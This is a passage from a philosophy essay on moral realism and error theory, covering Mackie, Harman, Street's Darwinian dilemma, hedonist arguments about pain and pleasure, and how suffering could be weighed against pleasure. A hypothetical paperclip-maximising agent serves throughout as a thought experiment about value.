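But the disagreement between these invented people isn't evidence for Mackie either. He needs actual people who agree on the facts and still disagree about basic principles. Utilitarians are an example. Some give preventing suffering priority over creating happiness, others give the two equal weight, and neither side has shown that the other is wrong about a fact. However, these utilitarians often have the same education and live in much the same way, so differences in ways of life explain their dispute less well than they explain differing attitudes to monogamy.

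Philosophers also disagree persistently about whether there are objective values. If persistent disagreement showed that there was no fact to disagree about, there would be no fact about whether Mackie was right. So I think his argument is strongest where people's moral views follow local custom, and fairly weak where those views have survived a lot of argument. Wiggins (2005), in *Objectivity in ethics; two difficulties, two responses*, more hopefully treats the difficulties Mackie raises as a challenge to study the resources of ethical thinking more closely.

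### What would be strange about objective values?

Mackie's second argument is usually called the argument from queerness, and *The Argument from Queerness* describes it as a collection of sub-arguments. Harvard University's *Mackie’s Argument from Queerness for Nihilism* (2018) likens its structure to that of an argument against phlogiston. Chemists once thought that flammable things contained this substance and released it when they burned, but nothing fits that description, so there is no phlogiston. Mackie similarly thinks that moral values would need a built-in demand for action, and that nothing in the world has one.

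Mackie's model of an objective value is Plato's Form of the Good. Anyone who knows this Form learns what to pursue and is thereby moved to pursue it, whatever they wanted before. If the badness of suffering were like that, the paperclip agent would shut down its furnaces as soon as it learned that suffering is bad. Mackie thinks such a property would be utterly unlike anything else in the universe.

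A realist can agree with him but deny that values need this power. People often know that they ought to visit a sick relative and stay at home anyway. The badness of suffering might give the paperclip agent a reason to stop without making it want to.

But Mackie sometimes states the difficulty in terms of reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes a later work in which he says that objective prescriptions would give an agent reasons "independent of that agent's desires or purposes". Otherwise, someone could admit that an act was wrong but deny that this gave him any reason not to do it. Passell (1995) replies in *Natural Fact, Moral Reason* that an act's hurting somebody is an ordinary natural fact and necessarily a reason against the act, though not always a conclusive one. Mackie could answer, much as Francén answered Huemer, that the hurting is an ordinary fact, but that its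 being a reason against the act for an agent who doesn't care would not be.

The argument also concerns how we could know about values. We learn about distant stars from the light they give off, but we couldn't detect a demand for action that way. Mackie concluded that we would need a special faculty for detecting values, unlike any of our other ways of knowing things. The obvious reply is that we know about numbers without seeing or touching them.

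A third strand, which Harvard University lists as a separate argument, concerns how values depend on natural facts. An exact copy of Carnival, with every creature and twinge the same, couldn't be better or worse than the original. We also say that an act is wrong *because* it is cruel, and Mackie asked what in the world this "because" stands for. The link isn't logical, since calling an act cruel but not wrong involves no contradiction, and it isn't ordinary causation.

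Naturalist realists have a simple answer if they think that being bad just is, say, containing suffering, because then there is no connection to explain. Non-naturalists have to explain why a natural fact and a separate fact about value always go together. Cuneo's appeal to what agony *is* would be one such explanation.

Jonas Olson, who defends error theory in *Moral Error Theory* (2014), puts most weight on the strand about reasons. He thinks realists can answer the worries about motivation, knowledge and dependence, but that it remains mysterious how a fact could favour an action regardless of what the agent wants or which rules she has accepted. This strand also seems to me the hardest to answer, because a privileged ranking with authority over the paperclip agent would need such facts.

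But calling objective values mysterious gives someone who already believes in them little reason to change their mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that error theorists could instead argue that all reasons for action depend on an agent's ends. The queerness argument would then rest on something like Williams's case against external reasons and be no stronger than that case.

David Lewis thought that part of the dispute was about words. He said that Mackie is right strictly speaking, because genuine values would have to meet an impossible condition. Loosely speaking, we can use the name "value" for something that deserves it imperfectly, such as what we would be disposed to value in suitable conditions. Lewis considered the choice between speaking strictly and loosely mainly a matter of temperament. Speaking loosely lets us go on saying that suffering matters more than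 paperclips, but agreeing to call something value wouldn't make a ranking based on human dispositions privileged.

### The cat and the proton

Gilbert Harman, in *Ethics and observation*, gives a different reason for doubt. Suppose you turn a corner and see children pour petrol on a cat and set it alight. You see at once that this is wrong, without having to work it out. A physicist who sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber may think just as quickly, "There goes a proton."

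To explain why the physicist thought a proton had passed, we have to mention his training, but it is also reasonable to suppose that a proton caused the trail he saw. If his training alone explained the thought equally well, the thought would be no evidence of a proton. To explain why you thought "That's wrong", we need to mention the burning cat and your moral outlook. According to Harman, we don't seem to need the further assumption that burning the cat really *was* wrong.

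Numbers don't cause vapour trails either, but Harman points out that physicists use mathematics to explain what they observe, so observation supports mathematics indirectly. Moral principles don't seem to have even this indirect support. Harman thinks that even if the children burned the cat precisely because it was wrong, their belief that it was wrong explains their act, and they could have held that belief mistakenly.

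Harman doesn't immediately conclude that there are no moral facts. Facts about the average American never explain what we observe about a particular American, but we have evidence for them because we can calculate them from facts about individuals. If we could calculate moral facts from facts about suffering in the same way, we would have evidence for them too. But we would need to justify choosing one method of calculation over another, which is also the difficulty with Harris's definition of "better".

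Nicholas Sturgeon, a naturalist realist, replied in *Moral Explanations* (1985) that moral facts explain things all the time. Hitler's depravity helps to explain what he did, and what he did helps to explain why we think he was depraved. Sturgeon applied an ordinary test of whether one thing is relevant to explaining another by asking what would have happened without it. If Hitler hadn't been depraved, he wouldn't have done what he did, and we wouldn't have thought him depraved. The wrongness of burning the cat also passes this test. For the children's act not to have been wrong, it would have had to be a different sort of act, perhaps bathing the cat, and then you wouldn't have thought it wrong.

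Harman could object that if we kept the act exactly as it was and took away only its wrongness, you would still have thought it was wrong. Sturgeon answered that if an act like that can't fail to be wrong, Harman would be asking us to imagine something impossible. He added that the physicist has the same problem, since he would still think he saw a proton if we took the proton away but kept the trail and his training.

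Sturgeon shows that *if* we may rely on our moral views, moral facts explain our moral judgements. But a paperclip agent with opinions about value could apply his test too. It could say that if Factory hadn't been the best world, Factory would have contained fewer paperclips, and the agent wouldn't have judged it the best. As Sturgeon says, physicists also rely on theory. But someone who refuses to believe in protons will eventually make worse predictions, while the paperclip agent's indifference to suffering doesn't make its predictions any worse.

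### The Darwinian dilemma

Street makes a related argument in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006). She starts from an evolutionary explanation of our judgements and asks whether a realist can still trust those judgements, rather than whether moral facts explain them.

Almost everywhere, people think that they have reason to stay alive, that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that they should return a kindness. They could have thought the reverse. But creatures who saw danger as a reason to approach, or kinship as a reason to attack, would have left few descendants. Street doesn't claim that we inherit finished moral opinions. She thinks that selection shaped simpler tendencies, such as a chimpanzee's feeling that a threat to its young calls for protection, and that these in turn shaped our judgements. If we had evolved more like lions, for instance,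 we might see nothing wrong in a male's killing another male's cubs. (She admits that the evolutionary story is partly speculation, and offers her conclusion on the condition that it is roughly right.)

A realist has to say how this history is related to the attitude-independent truths about value. Street thinks that both possible answers fail:

- **There is no relation.** Then relying on our judgements is like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer. We might land there, but it would be an amazing coincidence. Most of our judgements are probably false.
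- **There is a relation.** Then selection must have favoured ancestors who could grasp the truths about value. Street calls this the tracking account and argues that it is bad science.

Someone who gives the first answer may hope that reflection has corrected the distortions natural selection introduced into our value judgements. Street replies that we can test value judgements only against other value judgements, so if selection distorted all of them, it also distorted the ones we use as tests.

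The second answer is more appealing, since knowing the truth is usually useful. An animal that notices a predator can run away from it. But some truths are not worth knowing. Most animals would gain nothing from detecting radio waves of the lowest frequencies, and would waste energy on the organs needed to do it. Non-natural truths about value cannot physically harm anyone, so the realist has to explain how grasping them helped our ancestors.

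Street's rival explanation is that value judgements link circumstances to useful responses, much as a reflex pulls a hand away from a hot surface. People who thought they should feed their children fed them, so more of their children survived. This would have happened whether or not the thought was true. She argues that her account is simpler than the tracking account, clearer about how the judgements helped, and able to explain more. For example, people tend to favour their own group over outsiders, which many of us now think is unjustified. Street can explain this tendency by the benefits of helping relatives and people likely to help in return, but the tracking account can't explain it by the truth of the judgements behind it.

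Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, argues that the three main objections to tracking fail, and that realists can therefore resist the dilemma. Naturalist realists seem well placed to argue this, because natural facts can affect survival. If badness is a matter of injury and distress, it is clear why our ancestors needed to notice it. Street answers that people can notice injury without knowing that badness consists in it. Naturalists such as Sturgeon rely on their existing moral judgements to find out which natural facts are evaluative, and selection shaped those judgements.

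Perhaps we can grasp truths about value through a more general ability, just as we can do astrophysics although none of our ancestors had any use for it. Street finds it implausible that so specialised a capacity arose by accident, just as it would be implausible for an eye to arise as a by-product of something else. Her objection depends on the capacity being specialised. But if general reasoning is enough, the paperclip agent should be able to discover that suffering is bad, even if it then does nothing about it, and nobody has said what reasoning would lead it to that conclusion.

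Hopster observes that Street's difficulty concerns knowledge, whereas Mackie's also concerns what exists. Street's dilemma is compatible with a privileged ranking that puts Factory first, or one based on something no human has ever cared about. A realist could accept this and become a sceptic, but Street thinks giving up realism is more reasonable. If evaluative truth depends on our attitudes, breaking a bone is bad because we think it is and continue to think so after reflection, so it is no coincidence that the belief evolution gave us is true.

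### The goodness of survival

Some realists reply that selection and truth could agree without either influencing the other. Two strangers may arrive on a platform at the same minute because both have read the same timetable. Enoch suggests that the goodness of survival could play the part of the timetable:

1. Survival is at least somewhat good.
2. Selection gave our ancestors attitudes that helped them to survive.
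3. So those attitudes tend to favour things that really are good.

If this is right, we can reject the tracking account without accepting an unlikely coincidence. Our ancestors didn't need to detect truths about value, because selection was already pushing them towards something good.

Street has objected that such replies assume what is in question. "Survival is good" is the kind of judgement that selection would have given us whether or not it was true. Enoch's defenders answer that we can't defend any of our basic ways of forming beliefs without relying on them. Biologists who say that evolution gave us reliable eyes, for example, have used their eyes to study fossils. If Street lets us assume nothing about value, we can't show either that our judgements are reliable or that they are unreliable, because we have nothing to compare them with.

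I think this answer is partly fair, but the two cases differ. When we use our eyes to study our eyes, we sometimes find defects, such as the blind spot that everyone has. Enoch's argument could hardly show anyone that their values are mistaken. Social insects that had evolved to reason, and that cared only for their queen, could say that the queen's welfare is good and that selection had luckily led them to value it. A paperclip agent could say that paperclips are good and that its engineers had luckily built it to want them. Each argument is consistent, but at most one of the rankings they support is privileged.

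Realists can use the reply to defend a more modest claim, that whether or not survival is good, evolution gives us no new reason to change our minds about it. If survival is good, evolution pushed us in the right direction, and if it isn't, we are badly wrong about value and ought to be sceptics. This argument would let people who are already confident realists keep their view, but it gives nobody else a reason to adopt it.

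The goodness of survival also does little to settle our agents' disagreement. The suffering agent sees no final value in survival, since she would be as content with an empty world as with Garden. To defend the belief that suffering matters, the realist would have to start from the badness of suffering itself.

### Would reasons for belief go too?

Mackie wrote that a realist's best move was to look for "companions in guilt", other things we believe in that are just as strange as objective values. Many philosophers now choose reasons for belief. If you see smoke pouring from a window, you have a reason to believe that there is a fire, even if you would much rather believe that there isn't. The argument runs:

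1. If the arguments against attitude-independent reasons for action work, they work equally well against attitude-independent reasons for belief.
2. There are attitude-independent reasons for belief.
3. So the arguments against attitude-independent reasons for action don't work.

*Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011) describes a common response to Street, which holds that what we have reason to *do* may depend on our attitudes, but that it is crazy to say the same about what we have reason to *believe*. Street is willing to give up the claim about belief. In a note to her paper, she says she thinks her dilemma extends to realism about reasons for belief.

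Christopher Cowie defends error theory by attacking the first premise. In *Morality and Epistemic Judgement* (2019), he argues that we can understand judgements about evidence without appealing to the kind of authority that troubles people about morality. Smoke makes fire more probable, and this relation between two facts holds whether or not anyone is required to do or believe anything because of it. Someone who wants true beliefs, or just wants to avoid being burned, can use it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Cowie for the similar point that someone who thinks all reasons for action depend on our ends isn't obviously committed to the same view of reasons for belief.

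The paperclip agent fits Cowie's account well. It follows evidence closely because it would otherwise run out of steel. We can explain everything it does without supposing that it recognises a duty to believe what is probable.

Realists may object that an error theorist who takes this line can't say that we *ought* to believe her theory. That is true if "ought" means more than that the evidence supports the theory, but someone who finds her premises convincing will usually accept the conclusion anyway. A more serious worry is that what the evidence supports may itself depend on a standard. Someone who expects the future to be unlike the past will count the same observations as evidence for different predictions, and we want to say that he is wrong about what they support, not just that he uses a different standard. Cowie needs to explain this without reintroducing the authority he set out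 to avoid.

In 2014, Cowie also argued that the companions argument's two premises are in tension. Realists have to show that we should keep reasons for belief even though they are as strange as moral reasons. But if they do this by pointing to a special feature of reasons for belief, such as that we couldn't argue about anything without them, moral reasons may lack that feature. Even if the companions argument succeeds, it shows only that attitude-independent reasons are not too strange to exist, not that anybody's suffering provides one.

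### Pain as a test case

Pain seems to be the realist's best example, and Street discusses it separately. She considers only the claim that a person's pain gives *that person* a reason to end it. She thinks that if this reason depends on attitudes, other people's reasons to end the pain surely do too. She then asks what realists mean by "pain".

They might mean a sensation that a creature could have without minding it. Some patients report that after certain drugs or operations they still feel the same sensation but it no longer bothers them. Street imagines a further drug that makes a man with a broken leg enjoy the sensation. He should still let the leg heal, because he needs to walk, but it is hard to believe that the sensation he enjoys gives him a reason to get rid of it. Her Darwinian dilemma also applies, since creatures that enjoyed the feeling of breaking bones would have left few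 descendants.

Realists might instead define pain as a sensation that the creature having it automatically takes as something to avoid or stop. Street finds this definition more plausible. But then a sensation counts as pain only if the creature has a negative attitude towards it, so she concludes that the badness of pain depends on attitudes.

This conclusion is premature, because a realist can say that the bad thing is the whole state of having a sensation and hating it. The hatred is then part of what is bad, like Anna's desire about her letters, and need not be what makes the state bad. Nagel's argument about pain begins with the sufferer's wish for it to stop, so he never meant that pain would be bad even if nobody minded it. Street defines realism as the view that some evaluative truths are independent of *all* our evaluative attitudes, including unreflective dislike, and few realists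 about pain need to claim that much.

Street's evolutionary challenge still applies to this improved version. Selection explains both why we hate the feeling of a burn and why we believe that hating a feeling gives us a reason to end it. We would hold that belief whether or not it was true in the realist's sense. The belief that *other people's* agony gives us a reason is even less secure, because our concern for others varies with kinship and with their likelihood of returning a favour, as her theory would predict. To answer the challenge, a realist would have to show that we know pain is bad in some way that doesn't rely on the judgements selection gave us, perhaps just by feeling it.

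## Whether the feel of pleasure and pain settles the ranking

A woman who grabs a hot pan feels that something bad is happening, apparently without consulting her values first. Some philosophers think we know that pain is bad in this way. They think its badness is part of the experience, as its sharpness is, and that anyone who pays attention can find it. If they are right, pleasure is good and suffering is bad whatever anyone wants. Paperclips have no such value, because they don't feel anything. These philosophers might also have an answer to Street, since knowing how a burn feels may not depend on the value judgements that evolution gave us.

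### Goodness as a felt quality

The philosopher Sharon Hewitt Rawlette, in *Analytic Hedonism and Observable Moral Facts* (2023), defends a bold version of this view. She is a hedonist, and she calls her hedonism analytic because she thinks it is true by definition that pleasure is good in itself and pain is bad in itself. Her argument is roughly:

1. Pleasant experiences share a felt quality, and unpleasant experiences share the opposite quality.
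2. We can't describe these qualities accurately without calling them "good" and "bad".
3. We get our concepts of intrinsic goodness and badness from feeling them.
4. So being intrinsically good or bad just is having one of these qualities.
5. So we can observe that pleasure is good and pain is bad.

Rawlette supports the second premise by imagining a scientist who lists every quality of human experience. After recording colours, sounds and smells, the scientist is left with two qualities that only the words "good" and "bad" fit. A creature that had never felt either quality could still pursue things, but she thinks it wouldn't know what it would be like for something to justify the pursuit. An unfeeling paperclip agent would be in this position, with a goal but no concept of final value.

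Moore would object that it is an open question whether pleasure is good. Rawlette replies that the question seems open because "good" often means "good overall". She accepts that a torturer's enjoyment is as good, purely as a feeling, as the equally pleasant enjoyment of someone nursing an injured bird, but the torturer's disposition to enjoy cruelty is terrible because of what it does to everyone else. She thinks nobody can coherently say that pleasant feelings are intrinsically bad in every way.

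But the suffering agent can instead say that pleasure is pleasant but, as an end, neither good nor bad. She may be wrong, but she doesn't seem to be contradicting herself, as she would be if "pleasant" and "intrinsically good" meant the same thing. The third premise doesn't show that being pleasant is the same as being intrinsically good. A child may learn what "dangerous" means by touching a hot stove, even though being dangerous isn't the same as being hot.

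### Sinhababu's argument from disagreement

Neil Sinhababu, in *The epistemic argument for hedonism*, reaches a similar conclusion without relying on a definition. He begins with how deeply people disagree about morality. Near the end of the *Odyssey*, Telemachus hangs twelve servant women for being insolent and sleeping with his mother's suitors, and Homer treats this as a minor event in a happy ending. From such cases, Sinhababu builds an argument for giving up morality altogether:

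1. In any moral disagreement, at least one side is in error.
2. People disagree widely about fundamental moral questions.
3. So there is widespread moral error.
4. When error about a subject is widespread, we should keep only those beliefs about it that come from a reliable process.
5. If moral error is widespread, no process for forming moral beliefs is reliable.
6. So we should give up all our moral beliefs.

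Sinhababu then rejects the fifth step, because he thinks introspection is the one exception. We can use it to tell reliably what our own experiences are like. Someone looking at a lemon can notice that her experience of yellow is bright, and someone enjoying a meal can notice that her pleasure is good. People who think sexual pleasure is bad are responding to guilt or disgust, which he considers unreliable. Introspection can't reveal value in anything outside experience, so he recommends believing that pleasure is good and displeasure is bad, along with whatever follows from that, and doubting other claims about value.

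He gives Street a similar answer. Creatures that couldn't tell what they were experiencing would have formed worse beliefs about their surroundings, so selection favoured accurate introspection. Our belief that pleasure is good is a by-product of that general ability.

The argument won't persuade Street of realism, because its first premise assumes that moral disagreements are about objective facts. Sinhababu acknowledges that he is setting noncognitivists and constructivists aside. Even if we accept the premise, introspection could be reliable about how pleasure feels but not about whether it has moral value, just as we can see a banknote's colour but not whether it is legal tender. Many philosophers reflect on the pleasure of a meal and don't find moral value in it. Sinhababu can say that something other than introspection has misled them, but they can say the same about him.

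### From "this feels bad" to "this is bad"

"It feels bad" could mean that an experience is unpleasant, which is hard to get wrong but doesn't yet evaluate anything. It could also mean that the experience *seems* bad, but an experience can seem bad without being bad.

Hedonists can reply that experiences are an exception. A white wall may look red in the evening light, but the experience of red is just as it seems. Perhaps we can't be wrong about the badness of pain either. Joe Carlsmith rejects this reply in *Against meta-ethical hedonism* (2022). If the value of pleasure is a non-natural property over and above the pleasure, being directly aware of the pleasure doesn't make us aware of that property.

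Rawlette and Sinhababu avoid this objection by identifying goodness with the feeling itself. For Rawlette, being intrinsically good is having a certain felt quality, and Sinhababu thinks we can discover that goodness is pleasure, much as chemists discovered that water is H₂O. But they then face the same question as Yudkowsky and Boyd, because the paperclip agent can agree that agony has the felt quality they identify with badness and ask why that quality should guide its choices.

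Critics can also give a simpler account of what introspection reveals. While the woman is holding the pan, she wants the pain to stop, and the wish comes so immediately that it seems to be a feature of the pain. She can know by introspection that she has this wish, but not how every agent should treat every pain. "Pleasure is good" is also ambiguous. It might mean that there is nothing wrong with pleasure and that we often come to want it, which hardly anyone denies, or that everyone should want as much of it as possible. A composer who turns down a lifetime of drugged bliss to finish her opera accepts the first claim and rejects the second. Pleasure may feel the same to her as it does to a hedonist, so it is hard to see how the feeling alone could show that she is mistaken.

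A hedonist could reply that agony seems to *justify* the wish for it to end, not just accompany it, and that we want it to end because of how it feels. The composer may have good hedonist reasons to refuse. Rawlette discusses Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give people blissful experiences while cutting them off from the real world. She points out that people inside it couldn't help anyone else or notice that the machine was breaking down. She thinks plugging in would look a lot less crazy if a perfect machine made our help unnecessary.

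This reply explains some of our reluctance, but the composer may still want to write an opera rather than seem to write one. Feelings of justification can also mislead. A man with a phobia of moths feels that the moth justifies his terror. The burned woman's feeling is much more convincing than his, but we need a reason besides the feeling itself to trust hers and not his.

### Is unpleasantness part of the experience?

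If pain is unpleasant only because we dislike it, the woman with the pan may be noticing her own attitude rather than a quality of the pain. Street holds a view like this, and Korsgaard supports it by observing that lying down can make pain less horrible without, she thinks, changing the sensations.

Rawlette answers that pain normally has two parts: a bodily sensation, such as burning or throbbing, and a feeling of badness, which drugs such as morphine can remove. She argues that the part these drugs remove can't be avoidance behaviour, because people sometimes pull away by reflex without feeling pain. She also argues that it can't be a plan to avoid the sensation, because newborn babies feel pain without making plans. However, a baby might dislike a sensation without planning anything, so these examples don't rule out that the removed part is simply dislike.

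Stuart Rachels, in *Hedonic Value* (1998), tries to rule it out. He gives counterexamples to three accounts of unpleasantness:

| What makes an experience unpleasant | Counterexample |
| --- | --- |
| It represents damage to the body. | Loneliness and boredom are unpleasant, but they don't seem to represent injuries. |
| It makes the person inclined to end it. | Being tickled produces a strong urge to make it stop but may be barely unpleasant, while some depressed people have little urge to change their condition. |
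| The person dislikes it. | A blindfolded man who expects a hot poker and gets an ice cube may greatly dislike a sensation that isn't very unpleasant. |

Rachels concludes that unpleasantness is intrinsic to the experience, so that an exact duplicate would be equally unpleasant. He also asks why adding dislike to a neutral sensation should produce something awful. He doubts that drugs leave the sensation of pain unchanged. When his father took the painkiller Demerol, he thought that it turned a sharp pain into a duller one that didn't hurt.

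The ice cube example doesn't seem decisive. The man's terror is itself unpleasant, so his dislike may match the unpleasantness of his whole experience. Rachels himself allows that progress in psychology could change the balance of evidence.

Rachels also disagrees with Rawlette and Sinhababu about whether unpleasant experiences share a felt quality. Rawlette points to evidence that grief and physical pain use some of the same neural pathways, and that opiates relieve both pain and signs of separation distress in animals. Rachels finds no common feel in nausea, migraine and menstrual cramps. He suggests defining unpleasant experiences as those that are bad because of how they feel. On this definition, if any experiences are unpleasant, some experiences are bad. But he recognises that a sceptic can reply that nothing is unpleasant in that sense, and that we are wrong to call nausea unpleasant.

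A realist who lost this dispute could still argue that the whole state of having a sensation and hating it is bad, but she could no longer say that the sufferer simply finds badness in the sensation.

### From one person's pain to everyone's reasons

Even if the burned woman can feel that her pain is bad, it might be bad only for her. Rachels thinks that Nagel's argument from pain assumes otherwise, because "awful" could mean "very bad for whoever has it". He offers a replacement:

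- Her most basic evidence that her pain is bad is her experience of it.
- What seems bad in that experience is *this pain*, and it is incidental that the pain is hers.
- So her reason to end it is that this bad thing would stop.
- It would stop just as surely if someone else ended it.
- So everyone has a reason to end it.

I don't think this gets past the objection to Nagel. Nobody has ever felt someone else's pain, so nothing in the experience needs to mark whose pain it is. We can't infer from the lack of a mark that it doesn't matter who is in pain.

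Rawlette adds that when she is in pain, she feels that anyone who can help ought to. That may be true of most people, but the paperclip agent could regard it as a fact about what people in pain want from others. She also argues that the felt quality of pain doesn't refer to any particular agent, and that other people can end a pain just as the sufferer can. But the lack of reference to a particular agent doesn't make the quality refer to everyone.

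Her most promising argument is about personal identity. She thinks that a person's life is only a web of connected experiences, desires and beliefs, with no separate self that acts today and suffers next year. A man who goes to the dentist to prevent a toothache next year thinks that the future pain gives him a reason now. If no deep fact makes that toothache *his*, it is hard to see why it should give a reason only to him. An egoist could answer that the connections between his present and future experiences are what matter, or he could concede that he has no reason to prevent next year's toothache. The argument is therefore a real challenge to someone who cares about his own future, but not to the paperclip agent, which cares about its own future only as a means to more paperclips.

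Sinhababu's argument from one person's experience to everyone's is shorter. If other people have exactly the experience he has when he looks at a lemon, theirs must be bright too. Likewise, if goodness is an intrinsic quality of pleasure, anyone who has exactly his pleasure must have a good experience. But he doesn't define goodness in terms of reasons or motivation, and in *Pleasure is goodness; morality is universal* he contrasts his approach with the orthodox view that ethics is fundamentally about what we have reason to do. Suffering could therefore be bad no matter who is judging, and the paperclip agent could still have no reason to prevent it.

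### Could pain change the paperclip agent's ranking?

David Pearce (2012), in *The Biointelligence Explosion*, suggests that such an agent is missing something. He argues that a superintelligence worthy of the name would have to understand every possible first-person perspective, not just do well at mathematics or planning. We can set out the case against the paperclip agent like this:

1. What agony feels like is a fact about the world.
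2. An agent without experiences can't know this fact.
3. So an unfeeling paperclip agent doesn't know what suffering is.
4. Anyone who fully understood suffering would want to prevent it.
5. So an agent that is indifferent to suffering doesn't fully understand it.

Pearce thinks that ordinary digital computers can't have unified conscious experiences, partly because of a speculative theory about quantum effects in the brain that he admits isn't mainstream. But the first three steps don't depend on that theory. If those steps are right, a machine that feels nothing could predict every scream and still not be fully informed, and we have been assuming that the paperclip agent is fully informed.

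Suppose that engineers give the agent the capacity to feel, and it spends an hour in agony, so it now knows what agony is like. At the time, it may have wanted nothing except for the pain to stop. Afterwards, it remembers the pain perfectly and goes back to making paperclips, even when this causes agony to others. The fourth step implies that it can't have understood agony. But a torturer who has been tortured himself may know exactly what he is doing to his victims, and may use that knowledge to hurt them more. If we say that he doesn't *fully* understand because he doesn't care, we have made caring part of the definition of understanding. The paperclip agent would then fail to understand suffering in that sense, but it might not have missed any fact.

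Pearce could ask us to imagine a mind that feels everyone's agony as vividly as its own. Such a mind would probably try to end that agony, but since it would be in agony itself, this wouldn't show that it had recognised a reason to help others. It might also find it easier to stop itself from feeling their agony. Rawlette describes how the surgeon Paul Brand made gloves and socks with pressure sensors for leprosy patients, who couldn't feel when they were injuring their hands and feet. The patients ignored the warning signals. When Brand's team made the system cause pain in a part of the body that still had feeling, patients switched it off rather than heed it. A paperclip agent whose pain slowed production could likewise switch off the pain.

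Rachels's view makes a change of ranking even less certain. If unpleasantness is intrinsic, it is separate from our reactions to it. A species might generally avoid unpleasant experiences, pursue them or do neither, and might generally like them, dislike them or neither. The same options for pleasant experiences bring the total to 81 possible psychologies. Rachels asks why some strange creature couldn't know that its pain was awful without disliking it. Hedonists who separate badness from dislike make badness less dependent on attitudes, but they lose any guarantee that an agent who feels something bad will mind it.

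Sinhababu could still say that the agent is in error. He thinks that our moral feelings represent pleasure and suffering by sharing their pleasant or unpleasant character, just as feeling sad for a friend represents her accurately if she is sad. Someone delighted by the outbreak of a war therefore misrepresents the suffering it will cause. In *Naturalistic Arguments for Ethical Hedonism*, he argues that only pleasure makes pleasure accurate for every possible moral perceiver. A paperclip agent that had feelings and was delighted by a furnace full of people would then misrepresent their suffering. But if its delight represents the growing number of paperclips, it may be accurate, so Sinhababu needs a reason to think that the delight is about suffering at all.

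None of this shows that hedonism is false, since a privileged ranking could be correct for an agent that was never moved by it. Suppose that pleasure is good and suffering is bad because of how they feel, and that nothing else has final value. Then Garden would be better than Factory because it has more pleasure and less suffering, and the pleasure agent and the suffering agent would each be leaving out something that matters.

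But we still can't say whether Carnival is better than Garden. Someone who had felt both ecstasy and agony might know that one is good and the other bad without knowing how much ecstasy it takes to outweigh a given amount of agony. Rawlette cites research by Michel Cabanac and others in which people rated pleasures and displeasures on a single scale, then tended to make the choices that gave them the highest total. That is evidence about how people trade off their own experiences, but judging Carnival requires weighing some creatures' ecstasy against the agony of others. Rachels also argues that "hedonically better than" isn't transitive. If he is right, even complete knowledge of how every experience feels might not give us a ranking.

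## Whether suffering can be ranked against pleasure as a matter of fact

Suppose that pleasure is good, suffering is bad, and nothing else has final value. Outcome A contains 100 units of pleasure and 10 of suffering. Outcome B contains 20 units of pleasure and no suffering. To compare them we need an exchange rate, w, the number of units of pleasure needed to make up for one unit of suffering. If we can add these quantities, A is worth 100 − 10w and B is worth 20, so A is better only if w is less than 8.

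For Carnival and Garden the threshold is lower. Carnival has 100 units of pleasure and 40 of suffering, while Garden has 10 units of pleasure and no suffering, so Carnival is better only if w is less than 2.25. Someone who sets w at 5 therefore prefers A to B but Garden to Carnival. The pleasure agent acts as though w were zero, and the suffering agent acts as though no amount of pleasure could make up for any suffering.

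The correct value of w, if there is one, depends partly on our choice of units. If we measured suffering in units a tenth of the size, A would contain 100 units of suffering and the threshold would fall from 8 to 0.8, although nothing in A had changed. So "suffering counts three times as much as pleasure" has no definite meaning until we specify a unit of each.

### What we need in order to add

An ordinal scale gives only an order. The runner who came second beat the runner who came third, but we can't tell from their places by how much. On an interval scale, equal steps represent equal differences. Warming a room from 10°C to 15°C is the same change as warming it from 15°C to 20°C, but 20°C isn't twice as hot as 10°C, because 0°C is just the freezing point of water. A ratio scale, such as length, has a true zero, so two metres is twice as long as one metre.

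If we could rank experiences but not measure the differences between them, we could say that today's headache was worse than yesterday's, but we couldn't add headaches up. An interval scale would let us compare the sizes of improvements, but because its zero is arbitrary, it wouldn't let us compare total welfare between outcomes with different numbers of individuals. Suppose ten people have a welfare of 2 each in one outcome, and three people have a welfare of 5 each in another. The totals are 20 and 15. Moving the zero so that everyone's score drops by 1 makes the totals 10 and 12, which reverses the order. The same problem arises when we compare Carnival, which is crowded, with Garden, which isn't.

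In *Measuring happiness and suffering*, Knutsson (2016) argues that claims about the net balance of happiness and suffering among several individuals need a single ratio scale that covers both feelings and everyone who has them. For example, if Ann's suffering is twice the size of the happiness of each of Ben, Chloe and Diana, the total is −2 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 1. The figures can be approximate, but the ratios between them must be meaningful. If happiness and suffering were measured on separate ratio scales, we could double the suffering figures without misreporting anything, and the total would be −1.

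Knutsson doubts that happiness and suffering can be measured on a shared scale, even in principle. It hardly makes sense to say that someone has close friends five times as much as he is being deceived, and comparing amounts of happiness and suffering may be just as hard. Many economists share his doubt. A textbook passage that the economist Yew-Kwang Ng considers typical says that "no one really believes that we can actually measure utils", or units of utility. But Ng thinks happiness can be measured in this way, and Knutsson notes that nineteenth-century utilitarians such as John Stuart Mill didn't seem worried about comparing happiness between people.

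### Counting noticeable differences

Anyone who believes in the shared scale should be able to say what a unit is. In 1881 the economist Francis Edgeworth proposed the smallest difference in pleasure or displeasure that a person can perceive. We could slowly heat the water around a woman's hand and count how many times she noticed it becoming more unpleasant. If she noticed 30 increases, she would have 30 units of displeasure. We could count her pleasure at a warm bath in the same way, and then subtract one number from the other.

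The Swedish philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö refined the proposal by also counting "sub-noticeable" differences. Suppose the woman notices no difference between 44°C and 44.5°C, or between 44.5°C and 45°C, but finds 45°C more unpleasant than 44°C. Tännsjö concludes that 44.5°C is slightly worse for her than 44°C, although she can detect this only indirectly.

Knutsson admires the clarity of this proposal but has several objections. Fish can't tell us when they notice a difference. A woman who reports that the water has become more unpleasant may be judging how bad her new state is, rather than just reporting a psychological fact. And if Adam perceives twice as many increments of displeasure as Bob, that may be because he is better at telling experiences apart, not because his displeasure is greater.

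Tännsjö replies that classical utilitarians should willingly accept that people who discriminate more finely count for more. He adds that once we include sub-noticeable differences, the theory is biased against people who feel less, rather than against people who are bad at telling experiences apart, and that this is unobjectionable if only pleasure and displeasure matter. This is a good reply if more increments always mean more feeling, but the objection denies that they do. If engineers built a mind that could notice minute changes in a mild itch, few of us would conclude that its itch was worse than a burn.

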